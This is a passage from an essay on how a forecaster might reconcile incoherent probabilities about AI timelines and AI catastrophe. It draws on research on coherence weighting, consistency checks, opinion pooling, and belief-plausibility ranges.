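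Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed the data and describe the experiments. Fifty-eight psychology students gave probabilities for statements on 60 topics, such as whether Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether one or the other was. The first two probabilities should add up to the third. Suppose a student says 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6. The nearest coherent answers are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7, and the distance between the two sets is

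√(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.17.

One of the weighting formulas that Collins and colleagues tested shrinks a person's weight exponentially as this distance grows. At a medium setting, the student would get about 18% of the weight of someone whose answers were coherent.

They adjusted everyone's answers to be coherent before comparing the averages, so any improvement came from the weights alone. Weighting cut the average error by up to 21.4% on the general-knowledge questions and by up to 38.0% in a second set of experiments, in which 2,858 people received some of the probabilities in a puzzle about turtles and estimated the rest. Both figures are the best results from many combinations of formula and group size. The 38.0% also came from a task where applying Bayes' theorem gives answers that are both coherent and correct, which isn't possible for AI catastrophe.

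The general-knowledge result is closer to the forecaster's situation, but Collins and colleagues' explanation of it limits its relevance. Correct answers are always coherent, so someone who knows that Armstrong was first will give coherent answers without trying. Weighting helped most when the researchers spaced the related questions far apart, because people who didn't know the answer had trouble remembering what they had said earlier. Coherence therefore helped identify people who knew the facts. Nobody knows whether human-level AI will lead to catastrophe, so coherent answers about it can't come from knowing the outcome.

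People can also be coherent without knowing anything. In the turtle experiments, four people answered 0.50 to everything, which was coherent but badly wrong, and the strongest weighting formulas gave them a lot of influence. Coherence on one set of general-knowledge questions also only weakly predicted accuracy on another, and it barely helped when the related questions came one after another. The forecaster therefore shouldn't trust her conceptual arguments about AI just because her beliefs about other subjects are coherent.

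### Contradictions within a process

Researchers have begun to run similar checks on AI systems that make forecasts. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) sets out a series of logical relations that a model's probabilities should satisfy:

- A claim and its negation should add up to 1.
- Two wordings of the same claim should get the same probability.
- If one claim implies another, the second should be at least as probable.
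- The probabilities of P and Q should add up to the probability of "P or Q" plus the probability of "P and Q".

The forecaster can apply all of these checks to each of her own processes. Suppose her conceptual argument leads her to assign a 0.5 chance to alignment failing, 0.5 to oversight failing and 0.25 to both failing. By the last check, she should then assign 0.75 to at least one failing. If the same argument led her to assign 0.6 instead, it would be flawed whatever the truth about AI. Likewise, if her overall judgement gives 0.05 for catastrophe and 0.06 for extinction, it is inconsistent, because extinction is one kind of catastrophe.

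These checks are good because a careless process is more likely to fail them than a careful one. They aren't circular, because they don't assume that any of the process's answers are true. One difficulty is that people remember their earlier answers and adjust later ones to match. A researcher can avoid this with a language model by asking each question in a separate conversation.

The conflict among her 0.80, 0.25 and 0.05 is different because each number came from a different process. All three processes could pass every check above and still conflict. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) observe that when several classifiers' predictions break a logical rule, at least one must be wrong. They combined this with patterns of agreement to estimate the classifiers' accuracies to within a few percentage points on four real datasets. But they had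 many predictions to compare, so a classifier that was often wrong could show up in many conflicts, whereas the forecaster has only one conflict, which involves all three of her processes.

She could check her conceptual argument by estimating the risk in two ways. Carlsmith multiplied the chances of the steps that lead to catastrophe, while Cappelen and colleagues started from the ways humanity could survive. If she used both methods and got 0.08 from one and 0.40 from the other, she would know that her conceptual credence depended heavily on how she had set out the argument, without having to compare it to her timeline or her headline figure.

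### Estimates that change with the question

A process should also give about the same answer when the question takes another form. The Forecasting Research Institute found that members of the public fail this test badly when they estimate the risk of human extinction. The typical respondent gave a few per cent when asked for a percentage, but less than one in a million when asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and shown examples of other rare events.

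The two answers differ by a factor of more than ten thousand. In natural logarithms that is a gap of more than 9, but the forecaster has been using a standard error of 1.0 for her headline figure. We can't tell from the gap which format gives better answers. People who rarely think about small probabilities may use "a few per cent" to mean "very unlikely", and the examples of rare events may lead them to give odds that are too low.

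The finding concerns the public, and experienced forecasters may be more consistent. The forecaster can test this by estimating her p(doom) in several formats, some weeks apart. Suppose her answers scatter around 0.05, typically by a factor of seven in either direction. That would suggest a standard error of about 2.0 for any one answer, and errors shared by all the formats would increase it. If she uses 2.0 for her headline figure, keeps 0.4 for the timeline and 1.0 for the conditional credence, and treats the errors as independent, least squares raises her p(doom) to 0.15, compared with 0.095 when the headline figure's standard error was 1.0.

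This change wouldn't count the conflict twice, because her reason would be that overall judgement gives inconsistent answers, which she could have discovered even if her three credences had not conflicted. To compare the processes fairly, she should test the other two in the same way.

### How far a credence should move

Stability over time is harder to judge, because a good forecaster changes her mind when the evidence changes. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed how much movement to expect from someone who updates rationally.

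Let p be her credence now and q her credence after the next piece of evidence. She can't know q in advance, but its expected value must be p. Otherwise she should already have moved. Measure her uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and zero when she is certain. Then

expected (q − p)² = expected q² − p²
= p(1 − p) − expected q(1 − q).

The left side is her expected squared movement, and the right side is the expected fall in her uncertainty. Adding up the steps shows that the two are equal over any length of time. Her expected total squared movement from now until the question settles is therefore p(1 − p).

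For a credence of 0.05, that total is 0.0475. Carlsmith's estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood, which does nothing to settle the question. Each full swing adds 0.09², or 0.0081, of squared movement, so six swings add up to 0.0486. That is more than a rational forecaster at 5% should expect over the whole period until the question is settled.

A large total squared movement on one question doesn't prove that a process is faulty, because the rule holds only on average. Someone who gave a catastrophe a probability of 0.05 and then saw it happen would move by 0.95, a squared movement of about 0.90, without having made a mistake. The test works better on many forecasts from the same process.

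Carlsmith also mentions a more charitable explanation for such swings, which the researcher Katja Grace suggested to him. A person may hold only some of the evidence in mind at once, and different parts of it come to mind on different days. If so, each day's figure reflects only part of the evidence, and an average over many days would probably be better than any single day's figure.

The test also can't detect a process that ignores all evidence. A credence that stays at 0.25 forever has no movement and no fall in uncertainty, so it satisfies the rule exactly.

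### Carlsmith's gut feeling

In his essay on gut feeling and AI risk, Carlsmith applied the same mathematics to his own estimate. His 5% chance of catastrophe implied only about an 8% chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrived. When he imagined facing machines that outperformed humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more worried than that, so he concluded that 5% had been too low.

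He also noticed that his gut feeling changed in response to news he had already expected. He had thought language models would improve quickly, but he still felt more worried after trying one of the new models. If he had been confident that such a model was coming, seeing it should have changed his credence only slightly. He took this as a sign that his gut feeling hadn't reflected information he already had, which is partly why he now gives it less weight.

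Becoming more worried isn't always a mistake, even if it was predictable. Carlsmith gives an example from Grace about people in a boat who think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will find a sign saying so a mile downstream. They should expect to find no sign, which would raise their credence in dying to 10%. This rise is balanced by the 20% chance that they find the sign and their credence falls to zero.

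The forecaster has P(T) at 0.80 and a headline p(doom) of 0.05. If she becomes certain that human-level AI will arrive by 2040 and learns nothing else, her p(doom) should rise similarly, to 0.0625. If she expects it to be 0.25 on that day, her present p(doom) should be at least 0.20. This is the conflict she started with, but she may notice it more easily by thinking about her future credence.

A rational forecaster must also think there is at most a 1/x chance that her credence will ever reach x times its present level. If her credence is now 0.05, she should think it has at most a one-in-three chance of ever reaching 0.15. If she thinks it has a greater chance than that of reaching 0.15 within a few years, her 0.05 is too low by her own standards.

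This still doesn't prove that her conceptual argument is the more reliable process. Carlsmith points out that someone afraid of flying can predict that he will think a crash much more likely once he is on the plane, but he shouldn't raise his estimate now because of that. Whether to move towards a predicted credence depends on whether the future judgement will be better. Carlsmith trusts his future self because he will have seen more by then. That is a sensible reason, but it is a view about reliability that can't be derived from the mathematics.

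Past changes in a process's estimates are better evidence because they have already happened. If the forecaster wrote down her p(doom) before each of the last ten major AI releases and it rose every time, even though none of the releases surprised her, she would have good reason to doubt the process that produced those figures. Carlsmith warns that someone who finds that an old estimate was far too low should correct it at once, without holding back to make the earlier estimate look better.

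### Would the pattern have survived a different history?

Armstrong and colleagues propose another way to check a trend before anyone knows whether its forecasts are right. In their test, called counterfactual resiliency, a person imagines that history had gone slightly differently and asks whether the pattern would still have held. If small accidents could have broken it, there is less reason to expect it to continue.

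Armstrong and colleagues apply this to a model by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson treats the growth of the human brain, hunting, agriculture and industry as a series of revolutions, and uses their timing to predict when the next one will come and how fast it will be. Armstrong and colleagues think the dates could easily have been different. A different climate could have confined early humans to a few regions and delayed hunting and farming. The ancient Greeks might have started a slower industrial revolution, or Europe might have had less coal and industrialized later. Either Hanson's pattern depends on accidents like these, or the usual understanding of history is wrong about how much such accidents mattered.

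Moore's law does much better, provided that technological civilisation continues. It has already survived several changes in the technology used to build computers, so the loss of any one invention probably wouldn't have stopped it. The test did suggest that the law may rest on a hidden assumption of a free market, since Russian computers fell far behind Western ones.

The same test gives different results for two versions of Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns." The full version covers the evolution of life as well as technology, and a meteor impact or a worse Black Death could have shifted its dates considerably. When Armstrong and colleagues restrict the law to modern computing, it is about as resilient as Moore's law.

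METR's time-horizon trend seems to fall between Moore's law and Hanson's series. Several companies compete to build better models, so growth would probably have continued if one of them had failed. But the record begins only in 2019, and the doubling time since then has depended on how much companies chose to invest and when they adopted new training methods. If one important method had arrived two years later, the horizon might still have grown exponentially, but at a different rate. The trend is therefore a better guide to whether AI will improve than to when it will reach a given level.

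The test only partly meets the standard for non-circular evidence. Hanson's model shows that a pattern can fail the test, and the test doesn't assume that the pattern's forecasts are right. However, it relies on judgements about what would have happened in other histories, and nobody can score those judgements. Armstrong and colleagues present the test as a way to find out where people disagree rather than to rule models out.

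Conceptual arguments can pass this test too easily. The claim that resources are useful for many goals would hold in almost any history, so the test provides little evidence for or against it. The forecaster could learn more by asking whether she would have reached 0.25 if her history had been different. If she thinks working among superforecasters instead of AI risk researchers would have left her at 0.03, her credence may depend more on the people she met than on the arguments.

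### Stable, consistent and wrong

A merely erratic process will usually fail at least one of these tests, but a process with a constant bias can pass them all. Its estimates may hold steady under rewording, change smoothly with new evidence and agree with those of people who share the bias.

Suppose the forecaster starts with a 0.50 credence that a process is reliable, 0.25 that it is erratic and 0.25 that it is biased. Reliable and biased processes pass a test 95% of the time, and erratic ones 30% of the time. She treats the tests as independent given the type of process.

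| Result | Credence that the process is reliable |
| --- | --- |
| It fails one test | 0.12 |
| It passes one test | 0.60 |
| It passes three tests | 0.66 |

One failure lowers her credence by 38 points, while three passes raise it by only 16. More passes would hardly help, because they can rule out an erratic process but can't distinguish a reliable one from a biased one. She initially thought a reliable process twice as likely as a biased one, and passes don't change that ratio, so they can't raise her credence above two thirds. To go higher, she would need a check that a biased process is likely to fail, such as a comparison with a source that doesn't share the bias.

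## The view that no single credence should take the whole correction

The forecaster's tests can expose an erratic process, but they leave her unsure which of her three processes is least reliable. After her revisions, both catastrophe credences have a standard error of 1.0, so they tie as the least reliable and she can't apply the rule. Brown and Lindley (1978), in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, accept that some judgements deserve more weight than others, for instance because a person has more practice at making them. But they see no obvious reason why the less valid ones "should be disregarded entirely".

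### Averaging over rankings

Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that her conditional credence is the weakest, a 30% chance that her headline figure is, and a 10% chance that her timeline is. Each possibility leads to one of the three repairs, and each repair gives her a complete set of coherent credences. She can average the three sets, using those chances as weights:

P(T) = 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74
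P(D) = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.095.

Her conditional credence is then 0.095/0.74, or about 0.13. A commenter in *What do you do when you find out you have inconsistent probabilities?* suggested a more general version, in which a person treats her stated credences as inaccurate observations of an underlying coherent set and gives a probability to every possible coherent set, not just the three the forecaster is considering.

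Her credences would become incoherent again if she averaged the conditional credences in the same way. The average would be 0.6 × 0.0625 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.1375, and 0.74 × 0.1375 is about 0.102, not 0.095.

The reason is that a conditional credence concerns only the cases where human-level AI arrives, and those cases are more likely under some repairs than others. If she lowers her timeline credence, she gives human-level AI by 2040 a probability of only 0.20, so its arrival by then would be evidence against that repair. By Bayes' theorem, each repair's weight should be multiplied by its P(T) and divided by 0.74.

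| Weakest credence | Weight now | P(T) after the repair | Weight if human-level AI arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional | 60% | 0.80 | 65% |
| Headline | 30% | 0.80 | 32% |
| Timeline | 10% | 0.20 | 3% |

With the weights in the last column, the average conditional credence is 0.13, which matches the other two numbers.

Statisticians call this kind of averaging linear pooling. Pettigrew cites Dalkey's 1975 observation that linear pooling doesn't commute with conditioning. Averaging and then learning T gives a different answer from learning T and then averaging with the old weights. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) argues that we shouldn't require the two answers to match when the starting credences differ. That seems right here, because the arrival of human-level AI should change the forecaster's mind about which repair was best.

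*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) also reviews geometric pooling, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them and avoids the problem. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, it gives 0.75 for the timeline, 0.084 for p(doom) and 0.11 for the conditional credence, whatever order she works in. But her weights are credences in three rival possibilities, and the rules of probability require a linear average over those.

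The linear average also makes it easy to see which weights matter. If h is the weight on the headline figure being weakest and t is the weight on the timeline, then

P(D) = 0.05 + 0.15h
P(T) = 0.80 − 0.60t.

Her p(doom) depends only on h, so she doesn't need to decide how to divide the rest between the other two credences. She doesn't need to be sure of h either. If she thinks h is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.6, she can use the average, 0.45, which gives a p(doom) of 0.1175. Lindley and colleagues worried that judgements about reliability would need further judgements to reconcile them, without end. Here each further level produces another average, although she still has to start with weights that add up to 1.

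*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) raises a different objection, that fixed weights can ignore useful information. In its example, a man asks two professors where Richard Nixon lives and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor thinks there is any chance at all that Nixon is an extraterrestrial, the man should ignore that professor's answer about the address too. The forecaster could similarly give less weight to a repair that has an absurd consequence. But she would need evidence that the consequence is absurd, or she would be judging a process by whether she likes its answer.

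### The reply from defenders of the rule

Defenders of the rule object that averaging also changes well-supported credences. It lowers the forecaster's timeline credence from 0.80 to 0.74, even though she thinks there is a 90% chance that this credence isn't the weakest.

Suppose exactly one of the three credences is wrong, the matching repair gives the right values, and her weights are accurate. If she follows the rule, she revises the conditional credence and leaves p(doom) at 0.05, which is exactly right 70% of the time and 0.15 too low the other 30%. Her expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.15², or about 0.0068. Averaging lowers it by 30%, to 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.15², or about 0.0047, but her p(doom) of 0.095 is then never exactly right. For the timeline, averaging reduces the expected squared error by only 10%.

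The defenders can also question the 10%, because a credence can be the weakest of the three without being responsible for the whole conflict. To explain the conflict alone, her timeline would still have to be too high by about 3.5 of its revised standard errors. If she lowers the weight on correcting only the timeline to 1%, her timeline stays at 0.79. The objection therefore counts against careless weights, but it is no reason for her to treat a 60% chance as a certainty.

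### Going back to the evidence

Another option is to reassess the suspect credence from its evidence. Under the rule, the forecaster instead sets her conditional credence to 0.05/0.80 = 0.0625 without rereading any arguments about alignment or oversight. Because the new number is calculated entirely from the other two, it no longer adds any information to them.

This causes trouble when another credence changes. Suppose progress in AI slows, and she lowers her timeline credence to 0.50 but still thinks 0.05 is right for p(doom). If she calculates the conditional credence in the same way, it rises to 0.10, so she now thinks human-level AI would be more dangerous even though she has learned nothing about how dangerous it would be.

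She also loses accuracy by overwriting the conditional credence. Lindley and colleagues point out that when each estimate contains some valid information the others lack, combining them gives a more precise result than any one alone. If the errors are independent, with standard errors of 0.4 for the timeline and 1.0 for each catastrophe credence, combining all three would remove 46% of the variance in the logarithm of her p(doom), while overwriting the conditional credence would remove none.

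Brown and Lindley describe a case where someone resolved a conflict by finding its source. A government agency deciding how to regulate nuclear waste storage asked a senior official to compare harms to health. He said that one death was as bad as twenty cases of sterility, and that one impaired child was as bad as two deaths. Together these answers imply that one impaired child is as bad as forty cases of sterility, but when asked directly he said 1.1.

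In the first comparison he had been thinking about the effect of lower fertility on society, which didn't seem too serious, and in the last about the distress of a person who can't have children. Once he saw this, he considered both every time, and the conflict was fairly easy to resolve. If he had changed the 1.1 to 40 because he trusted it least, he would have dropped the personal distress from his judgement without noticing.

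The forecaster may likewise find that she was thinking only of extinction when she gave 0.05 but included permanent disempowerment when she gave 0.25. In that case the 0.05 covers fewer outcomes than the 0.25, and she needs a new headline figure however reliable her overall judgement is. Or she may have assumed that governments would react to early accidents when she gave one figure but not the other.

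Reconsidering the evidence doesn't guarantee that her credences will be coherent. If she goes back over the arguments and arrives at 0.15, her timeline implies a p(doom) of 0.12, which still conflicts with 0.05. She could then divide the smaller remaining correction by variance. She might also drift towards 0.0625 because she knows it would end the conflict. Brown and Lindley note that decision analysts commonly sent clients away to make their probabilities add up, and that this produced coherent numbers but no reason to think they were better than the old ones.

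### Do people fix conflicts by thinking again?

An experiment in Spain gives some evidence on how often people resolve conflicts in their own forecasts. For *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), Gomez, Rios and colleagues asked 96 people whether Theresa May would call an election in the next 30 days, whether Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a marijuana-based drink, and whether Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court competition.

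For each question, participants first gave a direct probability. They then estimated how likely success would have to be for the person in question to act, and how likely it actually was, before answering the first question again. The researchers expected a direct probability above 50% from participants who thought the actual chance of success was above the required level, and below 50% from those who thought it was lower.

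By this test, nearly 64% of participants were inconsistent at least once, and about 30% of the 288 initial judgements were inconsistent. When asked again, about 30% of participants changed an answer. Only 12.8% of the inconsistent judgements (about 11) became consistent, while 3.5% of the consistent ones (about 7) became inconsistent.

The experimenters didn't tell participants that their answers conflicted, so the experiment measures how often people fix a conflict they may not have noticed, whereas the forecaster has noticed hers. The test also depended on an assumption about how people decide to act, but her three credences break the rules of probability even without that assumption.

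Revised answers were more accurate than the ones they replaced, improving the Brier score by 0.05 on average. This is encouraging, but participants chose whether to revise, and those who didn't might not have improved by doing so.

Gomez and colleagues also calculated forecasts from the two intermediate estimates, using four formulas that forced consistency. The strictest gave 100% if the chance of success was above the required level and 0% if it was below. Its forecasts were less accurate than people's direct judgements. The three gentler formulas were more accurate than direct judgement, partly because they pulled the forecasts of people who knew little towards 50%. But about half of the forecasts from each formula scored worse than a constant answer of 50% would have. Using a formula to make a forecast consistent can therefore improve it, but consistency alone doesn't guarantee greater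 accuracy.

### Stating more than one number

The forecaster could also stop trying to express everything she thinks in one probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability but also ask, separately, how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

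Lohn illustrates the difference with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. She might reasonably put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, the share of stars among the sides she has seen. Her Belief, which measures the evidence for a star, is 1/6, because she knows of only one star among six sides. Her Plausibility, which is what the evidence against a star leaves open, is 4/6, because two sides are certainly blank. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three sides she hasn't seen.

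An expert's view can be written as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and the probability is C/(C + N). A probability of 0.25 could come from C = 0.25 and N = 0.75, which leaves no ignorance, or from C = 0.001 and N = 0.003, which leaves I = 0.996. An expert with the first set of numbers thinks there is a strong case against catastrophe, while an expert with the second hardly knows anything either way.

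In one study, a worried group put the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.25 and a sceptical group put it at 0.001. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, if the worried group had N = 0.0015 and the sceptics had N = 0.4995. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe. But nobody asked them the extra questions needed to check this, and Lohn thinks their written reasons suggest that their Beliefs did differ.

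For the forecaster, the conflict could seem to disappear. Suppose she splits each of her credences like this:

| | C | N | Ignorance | Probability | Belief to Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timeline | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 to 0.90 |
| Conditional | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.85 |
| Headline | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.62 |

If she treats each range as bounds on a probability, which Lohn warns isn't always appropriate, the first two rows imply a p(doom) between 0.02 and 0.77. Her headline range fits inside that, so her ranges don't conflict. But the probabilities in the fifth column are still 0.80, 0.25 and 0.05, so they conflict as much as before.

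A decision-maker who receives a range from 0.02 to 0.62 still needs a rule for choosing which part of it to act on. If a precaution is worth taking only when p(doom) is above 0.10, the range doesn't settle whether to take it, because Belief (0.02) is below that threshold and Plausibility (0.62) is above it. Choosing the rule may be as hard as ranking the processes.

The methods for combining such answers also give different results. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one popular rule gives 0.042 for both Belief and Plausibility, while another gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Lohn calls this an important shortcoming, and admits that people may answer the new questions less accurately because they have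 had more practice with probabilities.

The extra questions are probably most useful for deciding what to investigate. If the forecaster's 0.25 mostly reflects ignorance, further research could change it a lot, and she couldn't learn that from a single probability.

### Ranking before seeing the answer

With any of these methods, the forecaster can get the result she wants by finding reasons to distrust whichever process gives an unwelcome number.

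Brown and Lindley describe a similar temptation in government. An official had to give Congress estimates of American energy demand, and had up to a dozen ways to calculate each one. The answers sometimes differed by a factor of three or more. In the past, officials had often presented the estimate that seemed best and suppressed the others, because showing the conflict could be embarrassing. Nobody outside could check whether they had chosen honestly.

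As one safeguard, the forecaster could rank her processes, or write down weights such as 60%, 30% and 10%, before working out which repair they support. She should also record her reasons, so that she can't later replace them with more convenient ones. Ranking the processes first is difficult once she has seen the conflict, but she could describe all three to a friend without giving the credences they produced, and ask the friend to rank them. The friend might still guess that the arguments about AI catastrophe produced the highest credence.

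The forecaster could also commit to using the same ranking for other problems. Lindley and colleagues argue that assessing a person's reliability is worthwhile because the same assessment can be used for a whole set of problems. If she decides that conceptual argument is her weakest process, she should also be willing to revise its conclusions about other risks, such as engineered pandemics, even when that raises her estimate of the risk. A ranking made in advance can still be wrong, but she will have had less opportunity to fit it to the answer.

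### When the choice of repair changes a decision

Much of this effort is unnecessary if every repair leads to the same decision. Which credence matters depends on the decision. If she is considering a career that human-level AI would make obsolete, she needs P(T), which stays at 0.80 whether she revises her headline figure or her conditional credence. A government deciding whether to delay human-level AI would care more about P(D given T), which is 0.0625 if she revises that credence and 0.25 if she revises either of the others.

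The choice can matter a great deal. Brown and Lindley mention an American defence official who used several methods to estimate the number of Soviet soldiers in Eastern Europe and found that the estimates supported quite different defence decisions.

Suppose the forecaster advises a foundation that will pay for a safety measure if p(doom) is above 0.10. Revising the conditional credence leaves p(doom) at 0.05, so the foundation doesn't pay. Revising the headline figure raises p(doom) to 0.20, so it does. The average over rankings is 0.095, just below the threshold, but it would exceed 0.10 if she raised the weight on the headline repair from 30% to more than a third. She can't defend so small a difference in weight, so she has good reason to go back to the evidence before advising the foundation. If the threshold were 0.02 or 0.30, all three repairs and their average would lead to the same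 advice, and she could give it without resolving the conflict.
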